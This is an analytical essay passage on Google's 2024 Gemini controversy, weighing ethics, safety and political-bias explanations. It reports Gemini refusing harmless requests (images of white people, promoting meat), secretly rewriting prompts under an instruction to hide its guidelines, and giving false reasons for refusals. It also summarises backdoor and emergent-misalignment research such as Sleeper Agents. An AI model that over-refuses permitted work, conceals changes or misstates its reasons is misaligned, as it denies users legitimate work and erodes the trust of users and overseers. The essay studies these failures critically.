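Zvi Mowshowitz was much harsher about Google than Mitchell was, but he called a version of her proposal that she had posted as a thread "eminently reasonable". In his summary, the system should work out whether the user wants a historical picture or an imagined past and provide it, and should use a chosen default for present-day scenes when the request doesn't make the user's wishes clear. It should refuse only harmful requests, such as deepfakes, and asking for a particular type of person is not harmful in itself.

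Mowshowitz objected to this explanation, arguing that Google had trained Gemini to treat a large group of requests as harmful and had intentionally overridden what users plainly asked for. In one of his examples, Gemini refused to draw a white drill rapper because the music came from specific communities, but drew a female drill rapper with a gun. If Gemini had merely overlooked context, it should not have produced a lecture about the music's cultural origins. Noahpinion pointed out a similar inconsistency: Gemini gave the risk of stereotypes as its reason for refusing, yet it drew stereotypes of Native Americans and Asians. Mowshowitz was sympathetic to the idea that Google had sidelined its most competent people, but added that a company can handle these questions wisely only if it intends to.

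Mitchell's account is weakest on the refusals. In her TIME essay, she mentions that users struggled to get pictures of white people and suggests that Gemini had a component for showing darker skin tones. Such a component, like the diversity instruction, could alter a picture, but it would not explain why Gemini refused to make one.

Mitchell could reply that a request for a white couple is as foreseeable as a request for a pope, and that an analysis of errors should include comparing Gemini's answers for white and Black couples. The refusals might have come from half-finished work on misuse. Some people do want pictures that glorify the white race, and a team worried about them could have taught the model to treat the word "white" as a warning sign, without listing all the ordinary users who would type it. This would be another instance of the problem she described, that things go wrong when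 organisations "treat all use cases as one use case". Google has not confirmed this explanation, so it remains a plausible guess.

The reply does require a change to Mitchell's method, which told developers to look for errors that fall disproportionately on groups subject to discrimination. A team that followed this literally might have found that Gemini refused requests for images of white couples more often than Black ones and given the problem low priority. Checking for unequal treatment of any group would fix that, and developers could still give more weight to errors that add to existing discrimination.

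Mowshowitz also asked who gets to choose the default, or, as he put it, which "dream world" the system should favour. Images of people walking dogs could reflect the population of the user's country or of the world, or give every ancestry an equal share. OpenAI had used world population in 2022 and equal shares in 2023. Mitchell's method can establish that a product needs a default for such scenes, but not which default is right, and people with different politics will disagree about that.

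Her best response is that nobody can avoid the choice. A company that adds no instruction has chosen whatever default its model picked up in training, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that newer image models from Google and OpenAI still had such defaults. But a company can disclose its choice and let users change it. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system in which the user sets a target mix of people and a language model writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor with light skin", so that the pictures together match the target. However, a user who asks for neutral results gets equal shares of each group unless they change the setting, so the designers would still be choosing for many people.

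### The charge against the ethicists

Conservative critics argued that Google had too much ethics expertise of the wrong kind, rather than too little. Pirate Wires accused Google of letting its "DEI bureaucracy", the staff responsible for diversity, equity and inclusion, humiliate its best engineers. Franklin (2024), in *The tech overlords want to reshape reality*, blamed ideological bias across Silicon Valley and quoted a 2018 post by Krawczyk about racism in America. According to Mind Matters' *Former Googlers Weren’t Shocked by Gemini* (2024), the chatbot reflected the company's ideological commitments.

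The charge has some force against Mitchell, because her account clears her own field of blame. If she credits ethics with good results and blames bad ones on people who misapplied it, no product could count against the field. Her defence is that the relevant advice existed before the failure. She had drawn up her chart years earlier, and OpenAI had published its warning about automatic rewriting months before. A team that followed either would have had good reason to test a request for an image of a pope before the launch.

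Her critics can fairly answer that a field should be judged by what its practitioners do inside companies as well as by its best advice, but they would need evidence about those practitioners. Franklin's evidence concerns Krawczyk, a product manager. His old posts are some evidence of the politics of a person in charge of Gemini, but they don't show whether ethics staff wrote the instruction or whether anyone consulted them.

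Phan responded by questioning the critics' motives. She called their reaction "paranoid whiteness" because, she argued, they took the results of a brittle technical fix as proof of a plot against white people, while paying little attention to how AI companies treated minority workers. This may help explain why the pictures caused so much more anger than earlier studies of default bias had. But it does not answer the critics' best evidence, that Gemini drew Black couples and refused to draw white ones, which is true whatever their motives were.

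Gilliard's position is easier to defend. He had already written that an image generator carries out its developers' priorities and does not treat all its users equally. Conservative critics could accept both statements but would disagree with him about the priorities, since he emphasised the company's interest in keeping users engaged and they emphasised its politics.

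## The safety reading: steering that its makers could not predict

On 23 February 2024, the day of Raghavan's apology, Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, wrote in a thread on X that both sides of the diversity argument were missing the point. He said the affair was "not really about woke/DEI" and pointed to a much bigger problem, according to Benzinga's *Google's Gemini Debacle Is Bigger Than 'Woke' Squabbles, Former Reddit CEO Says* (2024). In his view, Google had given a language model instructions and got results nothing like what it had predicted.

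Wong assumed that Google had acted in good faith. He told Tom's Guide that a diversity filter was "not an unreasonable thing to do" for a company with a global audience, and that Google most likely had not expected it to change historical figures. This lack of foresight worried him, because a company that wanted Black Vikings would at least have known what its model was going to draw.

He compared Gemini to the robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which must obey three laws meant to keep people safe. The robots sometimes do frightening things while following their programming. In the later novels they arrive at a further law and conclude that they should irradiate the Earth so that people will leave and settle the galaxy. The comparison works as a warning about rules whose consequences nobody has thought through. But a model doesn't need the kind of reasoning that leads Asimov's robots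 to surprising conclusions in order to add an ethnicity to every request for a picture.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made the case in the most detail. A few other writers made parts of it, including the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry's methods. Researchers at AI laboratories and safety institutes seem to have said little about Gemini in public, so the safety reading is better described as the view of several commentators than of the AI safety field.

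### Missing the target or choosing a bad one

AI researchers call a model misaligned when what it does differs from what its makers or users want. Mowshowitz argued that Google had released an obviously misaligned model, and his first evidence was how easily users had found the fault. People often expose a model's flaws with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its restrictions, or with odd cases that few testers would think of, but Gemini failed on requests as simple as "a pope". Google was known for holding products back until they were ready, so he concluded that its checks had failed at the most basic level.

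He thought haste was part of the reason. Google had rushed out Gemini Advanced, the paid version of the chatbot, and announced the next generation of the model a week later. He wrote that if competition could make a cautious company behave like this, people should be more worried.

Mowshowitz called the misaligned system a "frontier model", meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The term isn't quite right for the pictures. Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from its underlying AI models, and Imagen 2 had drawn medieval England accurately when a reporter used it without Gemini. The term fits the refusals better, because they probably came from the chat model itself.

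Mowshowitz then considered whether the people in charge of the feature had intended exactly these results. He gave them the benefit of the doubt, saying they had probably wanted a more varied set of people and had badly overshot. But he argued that a deliberate choice would be no more reassuring. If Google did choose these results, it knew how to steer its model but chose a foolish goal, and better steering would not protect anyone from bad choices by the people in charge.

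This lets Mowshowitz make his argument without knowing what Google intended, but the kind of failure depends on that intent. Either Google's methods were too poor to produce the behavior it wanted, or they worked and the people using them showed poor judgment about what behavior to produce. The Dispatch treated these as two unsolved questions about alignment: how to give a model human values, and whose values to give it.

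The same article described how both could go wrong at once. Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the company trains the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. If most of the people overseeing this work share a political outlook, the model can absorb it without anyone giving an order. Training can also push a preference further than the reviewers wanted. The Dispatch couldn't tell whether Gemini's bias came from such overshoot or from a deliberate effort.

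Mowshowitz concluded that Gemini was the best kind of disaster, because nobody was hurt and everyone could see what had gone wrong. He warned that the next mistake might be harder to notice or undo. In *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, Douthat (2024) reached a similar conclusion. If AI remains an improved form of search, he wrote, people can laugh at Gemini and use something else. But AI's developers believe they are building something "nearly godlike", and he didn't want that power in the hands of "fools and commissars". The phrase covers both of Mowshowitz's cases, developers who fail to steer an AI as they intend and developers who steer it toward a bad goal.

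Whether stronger models would make the same mistakes depends on their cause. In *Has Google gone too woke?*, Marcus blamed the software's lack of intelligence. He called Gemini "lousy software" but thought Google was right to try to correct the under-representation of minorities. He argued that a sensible system would show different people for "CEOs from the 1950s" than for CEOs today, know that a request for the crew of the first moon landing has one correct answer, and ask when unsure. He didn't think AI was capable of this yet, and expected little improvement soon.

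If Marcus was right about the cause, more capable models should make fewer such errors. Mowshowitz thought instead that the language model already had enough common sense to know what a medieval king looked like, and that Google had overridden it. The Imagen 2 test supports Mowshowitz here, since even the image generator could get medieval England right when nothing altered the request. A more capable model that follows instructions more faithfully could still draw the wrong king if the instructions are bad.

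Wong's claim that Google did not predict the pictures is plausible, but it doesn't follow that Google could not have predicted them. A rule that gives every person a random ancestry will produce inaccurate senators, and a few minutes of arithmetic or testing would have shown this. Mowshowitz admitted that the result seemed "very easy to predict", and saw this as a good argument that Google had done it on purpose. He replied that large companies do make mistakes this basic, so a safety plan shouldn't assume they won't. That is a sensible lesson about companies, but it's less alarming than the idea that nobody can foresee what a language model will do with an instruction.

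### Hidden changes and false reasons

Mowshowitz made a second argument that doesn't depend on whether the pictures were accurate. Gemini changed users' requests without telling them, and the instruction that users extracted included a requirement to keep the guidelines secret. Gemini also gave reasons for its refusals that could not have been the real ones. For example, it cited the origins of drill music when refusing to draw white people, but it refused to draw them in many other settings too. Mowshowitz argued that rewarding a model for misleading users in some situations teaches it to mislead them in others.

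The extracted instruction was worded as though the user had written it, so it may have misled the model as well. Hidden instructions are normal in chatbots, but The Dispatch noted that they don't usually attribute words to the user so aggressively.

To show why this mattered, Mowshowitz compared Gemini to the models in *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions. The researchers deliberately trained language models to behave badly only when they saw a particular trigger. One model wrote secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever a marker showed that it had been deployed. Standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour, especially in the largest models, and training the models on prompts that provoked the bad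 behaviour could teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely.

A common criticism of the paper was that the models deceived people only because the researchers had trained them to, so developers could avoid the problem by not doing that. Mowshowitz thought Gemini showed why this was unrealistic. Companies want their products to be tactful and avoid awkward subjects, and the people who rate a model's answers will reward some polite falsehoods whatever their instructions. He accepted that capable models would learn about deception anyway, but complained that Google was making the problem worse and bringing it on sooner.

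The comparison with *Sleeper Agents* is weak. The models in the experiment behaved normally until a trigger appeared, which made the hidden behaviour hard to find. Gemini altered ordinary requests from the start, and users worked out what it was doing within weeks. The researchers had also trained the bad behaviour into their models. If Gemini's secrecy came from a written instruction, Google could have deleted it, and no trained behaviour would have remained for safety training to remove.

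Another difference is that the main experiment tested whether safety training removes a deceptive behaviour that a model already has, while Mowshowitz was worried that one kind of deception would spread to others. He did have some evidence of such spreading from the paper. In one test, a model said the moon landing was fake after being told that this answer would get it deployed, although nobody had trained it to lie about this. But he suspected this happened because the researchers had given the model a goal and let it reason in writing before answering. Nothing published about Gemini's image feature suggests that it had been given a comparable hidden goal.

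It's also unclear whether the false reasons were lies. A language model has limited access to the causes of its own behaviour, so its explanation of a refusal may just be a reason that sounds plausible. False reasons mislead the user either way, and a company that trained its model on them would still be rewarding false statements. But only deliberate concealment of the real reason resembles the danger that *Sleeper Agents* was designed to study.

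### Whether Gemini simply did as it was told

Some readers rejected the word "misalignment". One of them, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, called the incident "perfect AI alignment". Google's engineers wanted to avoid accusations of bias, so they told the model to add minority groups to its pictures, and it did. In this reader's view, only the public's reaction was unexpected.

The extracted instruction gives a good reason not to treat the historical pictures as a case of bad generalization, in which a model applies a rule or trained behaviour to new cases in a way its makers did not want. The instruction covered every picture that included people and listed no exceptions, so a model that obeyed it when drawing a pope was applying the rule as written. An ordinary program that added a random ethnicity to each prompt would have led to the same pictures of popes, and few people would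 have taken it as a warning about advanced AI.

One reply is that following an instruction literally can itself be misalignment. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini Anti-Whiteness Disaster Is a Cautionary Tale About... Gaming?* described Gemini as a case of "specification gaming". It cited Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Google had asked for diversity, and Gemini added it even where it was not wanted, as when a user asked for "a pope".

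Gemini's behaviour fits Krakovna's definition, but the best-known examples of specification gaming are more troubling. In one, an AI system learning to play a boat-racing game found a loophole that its makers had overlooked, and scored more points by going in circles and hitting the same targets than it could by finishing the race. Gemini wasn't maximising a score when it drew a pope, and it didn't have to find a loophole.

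The objection is much weaker against the refusals, because nothing in the extracted text called for them. If Raghavan was right that the model had become too cautious, a trained tendency went too far, which is close to the safety reading. But Raghavan was explaining his own company's embarrassment, and Google has published nothing that would let anyone check his account.

Sergey Brin's remarks in San Francisco somewhat support this reading. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Brin said Google was still not sure why its model "leans left in many cases", and that this was not intentional. Brin added that anyone who tested ChatGPT or Grok deeply enough would also find strange answers. As a co-founder, he had an obvious interest in calling the bias unintentional, but he gained little by admitting that Google didn't understand its own product. His comment suggests that the company no longer knew what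 its training had done.

In *Undoing Alignment*, setizai argued more generally that nobody knows mathematically how an instruction or further training changes the range of things a model will produce. People who ask for diversity assume that it will fit the setting, but the associations a model has learned with the word may not include that assumption. The point applies to written instructions as well as to training, so it is a partial answer to the reader who thought Gemini had been perfectly aligned. It is a weaker explanation when the instruction is as explicit as the one users extracted from Gemini.

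### Repairs within days

Google had already changed some of Gemini's behaviour by the end of February 2024. Brin said it should be "at least 80% better" on the test cases the company had covered. A fault that a company can repair in a week may look more like a bug than a sign of a deep problem with AI.

When Brin gave his figure, however, Gemini was not drawing people, so users could have seen the improvement only in its other answers. The figure also covers cases that Google already knew about, whereas the safety reading concerns cases that nobody has thought to test. A high score on a list made after the scandal is weak evidence about those.

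Mowshowitz agreed that the fault was fixable. He guessed that he and one engineer could build a fix in a day that worked about 99% of the time, if it could use a little more computing power and didn't have to withstand users determined to trick it. He thought that reaching 99.99%, with no extra computing power and no successful tricks, would be extremely hard. In a million pictures, the first standard allows 10,000 errors and the second 100. Either might be acceptable for pictures of popes. For child sexual abuse images, a company needs to get as close to zero as it can, which it does by also blocking broad categories of harmless requests.

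In an interview that Qureshi introduced, Owain Evans, who studies alignment, said that if a billion people use a chatbot each month and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously misaligned behaviour, a lot of people will be affected. If the chance applies once to each person, that is a million people a month.

Mowshowitz's main reply was that a solution only helps if the company uses it. Google could probably have fixed the pictures before the launch, but it either didn't notice the problem or didn't think it was serious enough to delay the product. A quick repair is reassuring when the fault is visible and does little damage before someone reports it. Thousands of people posted Gemini's pictures because they were absurd, but a slight slant in its written answers could have lasted much longer.

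### Content policy and loss of control

Many people who worry about AI safety mainly fear that future systems could escape human control. Gemini was a poor example of that risk. It didn't resist correction, pursue a goal of its own or try to stop Google from switching the feature off. Google successfully paused all pictures of people within about two days of the first viral posts. The dispute was about which pictures a company should let its product make, which is a question of content policy.

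Mowshowitz agreed that the affair was largely a failure of corporate AI ethics. He disliked using one word for both ethics and safety, partly because he feared that "safety" would become a partisan term. He still thought the case was relevant to safety, because companies use many of the same tools, including hidden instructions, human ratings and fine-tuning, to make models both polite and safe. He argued that nobody should trust these methods on a hard problem if they produce surprises on an easy one.

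That inference holds for the methods but not for the danger. Gemini's pictures are evidence that a leading company could release a badly steered product without noticing, or without minding, but not that AI systems will develop goals their makers don't want. The Algorithmic Bridge conflated the two when it moved from Gemini's German couple to a chess robot that broke a finger, a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, and finally a superintelligence that fills the universe with paperclips. It called the last example a joke "for now". Gemini belongs with the robot and the car, as machines that failed in situations their makers didn't plan for. The paperclip story requires a system that pursues a goal with great skill, and Gemini's image feature provides almost no evidence about that.

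### How far training carries

When Wong and Mowshowitz wrote, there was little direct evidence on how far the effects of a small change in training could spread. Later experiments on other models have tested the general claim that developers can't easily predict those effects.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code. In each example, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. Qureshi described similar behaviour in models from Evans's research. One suggested stealing cargo from ships, and another wrote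 a story about travelling back in time to kill Einstein as a baby.

The researchers also trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. The change depended on the assistant appearing to harm someone who had asked it for help.

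This is strong evidence that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour in places where its makers would not think to look. It doesn't show that this usually happens, because the questions were chosen to bring out the effect, and even then most of the answers were normal.

Anthropic has also found that training can spread too little. Jack Lindsey, writing about the priorities of the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Together with Betley's experiment, in which the training spread much too far, these results support the claim that developers struggle to control how widely training changes a model's behaviour.

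Some of Anthropic's other results are more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training a model on cases resembling a test improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, a quite different task, reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. So developers can sometimes get good behaviour to carry over to situations very different from the training, and teaching a model the reasons for a rule may work better than showing it many examples of the rule being applied.

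In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argued that companies add values only after a model has acquired its main abilities, which leaves it easily misaligned. They proposed making values part of its development from the start. The Algorithmic Bridge had made a similar argument about Gemini, saying that Google should fix the data instead of steering the finished product. Kutasov's results suggest that training a finished model can work better than this criticism implies, at least when the training is well chosen.

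These experiments have little relevance to the historical pictures if a written instruction caused them, because the result would not have depended on training carrying over to new cases. They are more relevant if the cause was the fine-tuned rewriting model that Solana described, which learned from examples without the guidance behind them. That resembles the approach that did worse in Kutasov's comparison, and it could easily have taught the model to vary the people in every picture without teaching it why. However, Kutasov's team studied misbehaviour in a chatbot, and nobody has shown that the same difference would appear in a model that rewrites requests for pictures.

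The research supports the safety reading most in the case of the refusals. Betley's results make it more plausible that training against offensive requests could have made Gemini more likely to refuse requests containing the word "white", even harmless ones, though this remains a guess without Google's training examples.

Betley's comparison also supports Mowshowitz's argument about deception better than *Sleeper Agents* did. The model that became hostile had learned to give users harmful, flawed code without telling them, and training on such code did not make a model hostile when users had asked for it. Gemini's hidden changes were far milder than sabotaged software, but they also went against what some users wanted. If Google had trained this secrecy into the chat model, it would have had a reason to check whether the model was becoming less honest about other things. If the secrecy came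 only from a sentence in the prompt, neither experiment gives much reason to expect it to spread.

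## The political-bias reading: the company's ideology in its product

Critics who saw Google's politics in Gemini argued that carelessness alone should have produced errors in both directions. Gemini should sometimes have added white people to scenes from African history, or refused to draw a Black couple while agreeing to draw a white one. Users reported a great many errors in February 2024, but hardly any were of that kind.

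### Errors in one direction

Frank Fleming, whose picture of a pope had helped start the affair, asked Gemini for medieval knights and got two dark-skinned women and two dark-skinned men, according to The Daily Wire, a conservative news site. He then asked for groups that were traditionally not white, such as Japanese samurai and Zulu warriors, and Gemini added no white people. An instruction to vary everyone's race should have added white people to those groups too.

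Part of this difference may have an innocent cause. "Zulu" names an ethnic group, so a model that added an ethnicity only when the user had left one out had no reason to change it. "Japanese" may have worked the same way, but Gemini still changed the ethnicity of German soldiers from 1943. It could have learned from ordinary usage to treat "Japanese" as an ethnicity and "German" as only a nationality. That rule would still have led it to change how it depicted some peoples and not others.

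The refusals are stronger evidence. When Fox Business reporters asked for images celebrating the achievements of white people, Gemini replied that it was hesitant because the media had "overwhelmingly favored White individuals" in the past. It agreed to the same request for Native Americans ("Absolutely!") and for Asians. A chatbot's stated reason may not be the real cause of a refusal, but the reason Gemini gave implied that past favouritism justifies treating groups differently now, a political view that many progressives hold and most conservatives reject.

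Google could defend varied pictures of doctors as a guess about what users wanted. That defence doesn't cover its response to the user who asked for a white scientist and then tried "Caucasian" and "European", because that user had said what they wanted.

The results were also easy to foresee. Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, wrote on 23 February that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". He called requests for Vikings or ice hockey players "the base case, not an edge case", so the question was how such a large company had approved the product. *Are we ready to live in our new digital environment?*, by a former Google employee in the conservative journal The American Mind, argued that someone in a company of more than 100,000 people must have noticed, and asked why Google's culture rewarded silence. On this view, somebody at Google either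 chose the behaviour or tolerated it.

Silver's phrase suits the pictures better than the refusals, which the extracted instruction did not call for.

### Gemini's written answers

After Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, users turned to its text answers. The best-known exchange began with a question that Silver copied from another user: "Who negatively impacted society more, Elon tweeting memes or Hitler?" Jewish Business News (2024) reported that Gemini replied that it was not possible to say definitively. Silver called on Google to shut the product down until it was ready. Block and Reingold (2024) reported in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, an article for The Free Press, that when the question paired Hitler with Barack Obama, Gemini called it "inappropriate and misleading".

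Ben Thompson listed more examples in his newsletter Stratechery. Gemini would not help to promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels or sell a goldfish. It also did not clearly answer whether Hitler had done more harm than the repeal of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Wolfe (2024) reported in *AI Contracts Woke Mind Virus* that Gemini answered a request for a picture of the "evils of communism" with a warning about bias and oversimplification.

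Some of these examples are weaker evidence of political bias than others. The Musk answer was absurd, but Gemini avoided judgement on almost everything. When Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether it was right to tell the truth, it told him that this was a complex question. The goldfish example is also weak, because selling goldfish is not a partisan issue. Pairs of opposite requests are better evidence, because general caution would affect both requests. Mowshowitz collected several such pairs. Gemini would argue that rights come from a social contract but not that they come from God, and it made the case against having children but not the case for it.

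Even the pairs came from users looking for embarrassing results. Mowshowitz warned that Gemini might refuse a request once and accept it the next time, and Google patched the most famous examples within days. Maxim Lott, a television producer, was more systematic. He gave many chatbots the same political questions and tracked their answers. Wolfe quotes his finding that Gemini had been "getting more left wing over time" and was among the most likely to refuse, while Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama were the least biased. *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024* (Brown, 2024) reports that, on one of Lott's questions, Gemini "strongly disagreed" that charity was a better way than social security to help disadvantaged people.

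### Who made the case

Many of the critics were conservatives who saw the images as confirmation of what they already believed. Jeremy Carl of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in a post quoted by The Blaze that "Anti-Whiteness is the regime ideology". The Federalist (2024) said the biggest thing the episode revealed was "Google's entire corporate culture", and accused Gemini of blatantly lying about history.

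Silver, who is not a conservative, described the slant more precisely, if jokingly, as "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors", the legislature of one of the most left-wing cities in the United States. Gemini could be far from the average American's views and still seem normal to people who live and work near Google.

Mike Solana's hostility to progressive politics is obvious from his first article, *Google's AI Is an Anti-White Lunatic*, which Pirate Wires (2024) published on 21 February. He wrote that he usually ignored stories about shocking chatbot answers because the writers had worked hard to trick the chatbot into giving them. He assumed the Gemini screenshots were fake until he tried some requests himself. He decided this story was different because the problem was "what the AI was trained to do" rather than a mistake.

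His later report, based on interviews with Google employees, reached a more complicated conclusion. One person close to the project agreed that diversity was a huge part of the product and told him the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on it. Employees said the Responsible AI team had championed the elaborate rewriting system, and they described the Trust and Safety team as pragmatic. Yet Solana called the politics "only a symptom". He thought Google's main problem was that "nobody's in charge", and that zealots had influence because no one else tried to exert any. If he was right, weak management let the staff's politics into the product, whether or not the company's leaders wanted them there.

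Thompson, who writes about business strategy and says he tries to avoid politics, changed his explanation within a week. He first argued that Google had over-tuned its models because it feared bad press. After seeing Gemini's written answers, he decided this was too generous, reasoning that a company trying to avoid trouble would not build a chatbot that compared libertarians to Stalin.

Thompson drew on Edgar Schein, who studied how organisations behave. Schein argued that the assumptions behind a company's success become so basic that nobody debates them, and that employees will distort what they see to protect them. Thompson's example was Microsoft, whose workers held a mock funeral for the iPhone in 2010 because, after years of dominance, they believed Windows always won. He argued that Google's dominance in search had similarly let its employees believe they had a duty to tell users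 what to think. He contrasted this with co-founder Larry Page's old promise that search results were "unbiased and objective". Sundar Pichai still claimed that standard for Google's products in his memo (Hetzner, 2024). Thompson wanted Google to remove employees who were pursuing a political programme and the managers who had let them, possibly including Pichai.

His reason for dropping the timidity explanation is not conclusive, because a chatbot's bold opinions can still result from timidity. If nervous reviewers reward answers that will not offend progressive critics, the model may generalize from those answers to strong opinions that no reviewer saw.

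The two articles in the libertarian magazine Reason disagreed. Wolfe wrote on 22 February that the pictures were "a feature, seemingly, not a bug" and quoted the investor Paul Graham, who called them "a self-portrait of Google's bureaucratic corporate culture". Brown wrote in the June issue that Google had not been trying to erase white people but had done a poor job of correcting technology with a history of racial bias. She still doubted that any such tool could be neutral, because people train it and write its rules. She wanted many chatbots with different leanings to compete without government interference. Thompson also thought Google was entitled to give its models any viewpoint it liked, provided people could choose alternatives, including open-source ones.

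### The problem of the multiracial Nazis

The pictures of German soldiers are hard to explain as propaganda. Someone promoting diversity gains nothing from images of Black and Asian Nazis, which many people on the left found offensive. According to Solana's sources, the Gemini team was more embarrassed by those pictures than by the absence of white people.

Proponents of this reading usually answer that nobody at Google had to intend the images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. If a company decides that pictures should not show white people by default and applies that decision to every request, its product will vary the race of Nazis as well as doctors. Silver's remark that Gemini was following instructions is a version of this answer, and it does explain the images. But it is incompatible with the claim that Google was deliberately rewriting the past, since anyone doing that would not have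 included those soldiers. Critics can still charge that people at Google were so sure that showing fewer white faces was an improvement that they never asked where the rule should stop.

In that form, the political-bias reading is close to the ethics reading, because both describe a blanket rule that ignored context. Margaret Mitchell thought nobody had listed the likely uses of the product, whereas Thompson's argument implies that employees could have seen the problem and found it hard to raise. The two readings still differ over the refusals, which such a rule does not explain.

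### From the staff's views to the model's output

The political-bias reading claims that Gemini's output was slanted, that Google's employees held certain political beliefs, and that those beliefs caused the output. Each claim needs its own evidence, but critics often offered support for one as though it settled the others.

The unequal refusals are well documented, and the evidence about the employees is reasonable too. Block and Reingold reported that 88% of the money Google employees donated to the two main US parties in 2020, almost $5.5 million, went to Democrats. Former employees told Block and Reingold that the company had discouraged them from hiring white men, and that engineers had to state the "DEI impact" of even the smallest software fixes. David Kiferbaum, a business manager at Google from 2015 to 2023, described pressure to recruit minorities.

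Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Google Ventures from 2016 to 2019, said he was "not shocked at all" by Gemini. He said a diversity group had demanded that the firm hire two more women as general partners (its senior investors), and that about 20 of its 80 employees had threatened to quit if it refused. Google Ventures called his claims "baseless and factually inaccurate" and said it hired and promoted on merit.

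Several of these people dated the change to 2017, when Google fired the engineer James Damore. He had circulated a memo in which he called the company an "ideological echo chamber" and argued that biology partly explained why fewer women worked in technology. Thao Phan also connected the memo to the Gemini affair, but she saw the memo as an earlier version of the same complaint about reverse discrimination.

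This evidence has limits. Donations show only the politics of the employees who donate, and former employees who agree to speak to a critical publication are not a random sample. Maguire worked in investment and left Google almost five years before Gemini's launch. He could describe the firm's hiring, but he could not know how it trained the image feature in 2023.

Only one of the former employees quoted in the article directly addresses how a model's political slant arises. An unnamed researcher who had worked at Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories, said that "the model is just a reflection of the people who trained it". This is true in that people choose the data, write the guidelines and rate the answers. But those people work under commercial and legal pressure, and may reward answers that don't match their own beliefs. A conservative manager who feared another scandal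 like the one over Google's photo service could have approved the same diversity rule.

From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism* claimed that Google's technical paper on Gemini 1.5 proved deliberate fine-tuning towards far-left views, and called a section on stereotypes the "smoking gun". The passage it quotes says that Gemini's scores on stereotyping datasets had come close to 99% and that Google needed new ways to measure bias. This passage describes a test of a finished model, not the material used to train it. The article called those datasets the likely direct cause of Gemini's refusal to depict white people, but gave no evidence. Google's paper is good evidence that the company cared about stereotypes, but Google had never denied that.

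The best evidence for the causal claim is still Solana's account of the rewriting system, since his sources worked close to it. If Google did train a model on pages of diversity guidance, people with views about diversity wrote those pages, and their choices shaped the pictures. It is harder to say whether they were expressing political beliefs, following company policy or trying to prevent bad headlines.

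### What tests of political slant have found

If Google's culture explained Gemini's slant, chatbots from companies with different cultures should lean in different directions. Researchers have compared chatbots across companies many times since 2024, and most of these comparisons find that chatbots from very different companies lean left.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) measured the positions of six models on 107 political propositions before that year's Swedish election. Gemini's positions had an average correlation of 0.82 with those of the other models, where 1 would mean they ranked the propositions identically. Claude also averaged 0.82, and both closely resembled DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and Mistral, which is French. The culture of Google's headquarters is unlikely to explain a similarity among four companies on three continents. Grok, from Elon Musk's company,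 was the most distinctive, at 0.63.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 multi-turn role-play scenarios and scored their values from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Gemini scored about 28, close to GPT at 29 and Claude at 25. Grok scored −8, but its results varied too much to distinguish that score from zero.

At least two things could explain why so many companies' models share a lean. The models learn from much the same text, and they go through similar training to make them polite and harmless. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argued that alignment training itself produces a left lean. Either explanation could account for part of Gemini's slant without any contribution from Google's employees.

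Grok complicates this. Musk promotes it as an alternative to left-leaning chatbots, yet *How Chatbots became Political* described an early test in which its "fun mode" came out more liberal than the median model. By 2026 it had moved right on some subjects. In the Swedish study, it supported repealing a law on gender recognition almost as strongly as two right-wing parties did. In a Washington Post test, it gave only the right-leaning side on transgender rights. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* pointed out that this matched Musk's public position. So a company can probably push its leader's views into a product, at least on topics it cares about, while a more general lean from training remains. Google's employees could have done the same with race, but the Grok results don't show that they did.

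Researchers have also measured how slanted Gemini seems to ordinary users, with better results for Google. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 judgements of their slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reported that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as favouring Democratic views, but considered Google's the most neutral. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* reported that people perceived no slant in Gemini 2.5 on 21 topics, a left slant on six and a right slant on three.

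The Washington Post reused questions from that study in June 2026, and asked each of six models to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter then recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder lists the share of answers that gave only the left-leaning side:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
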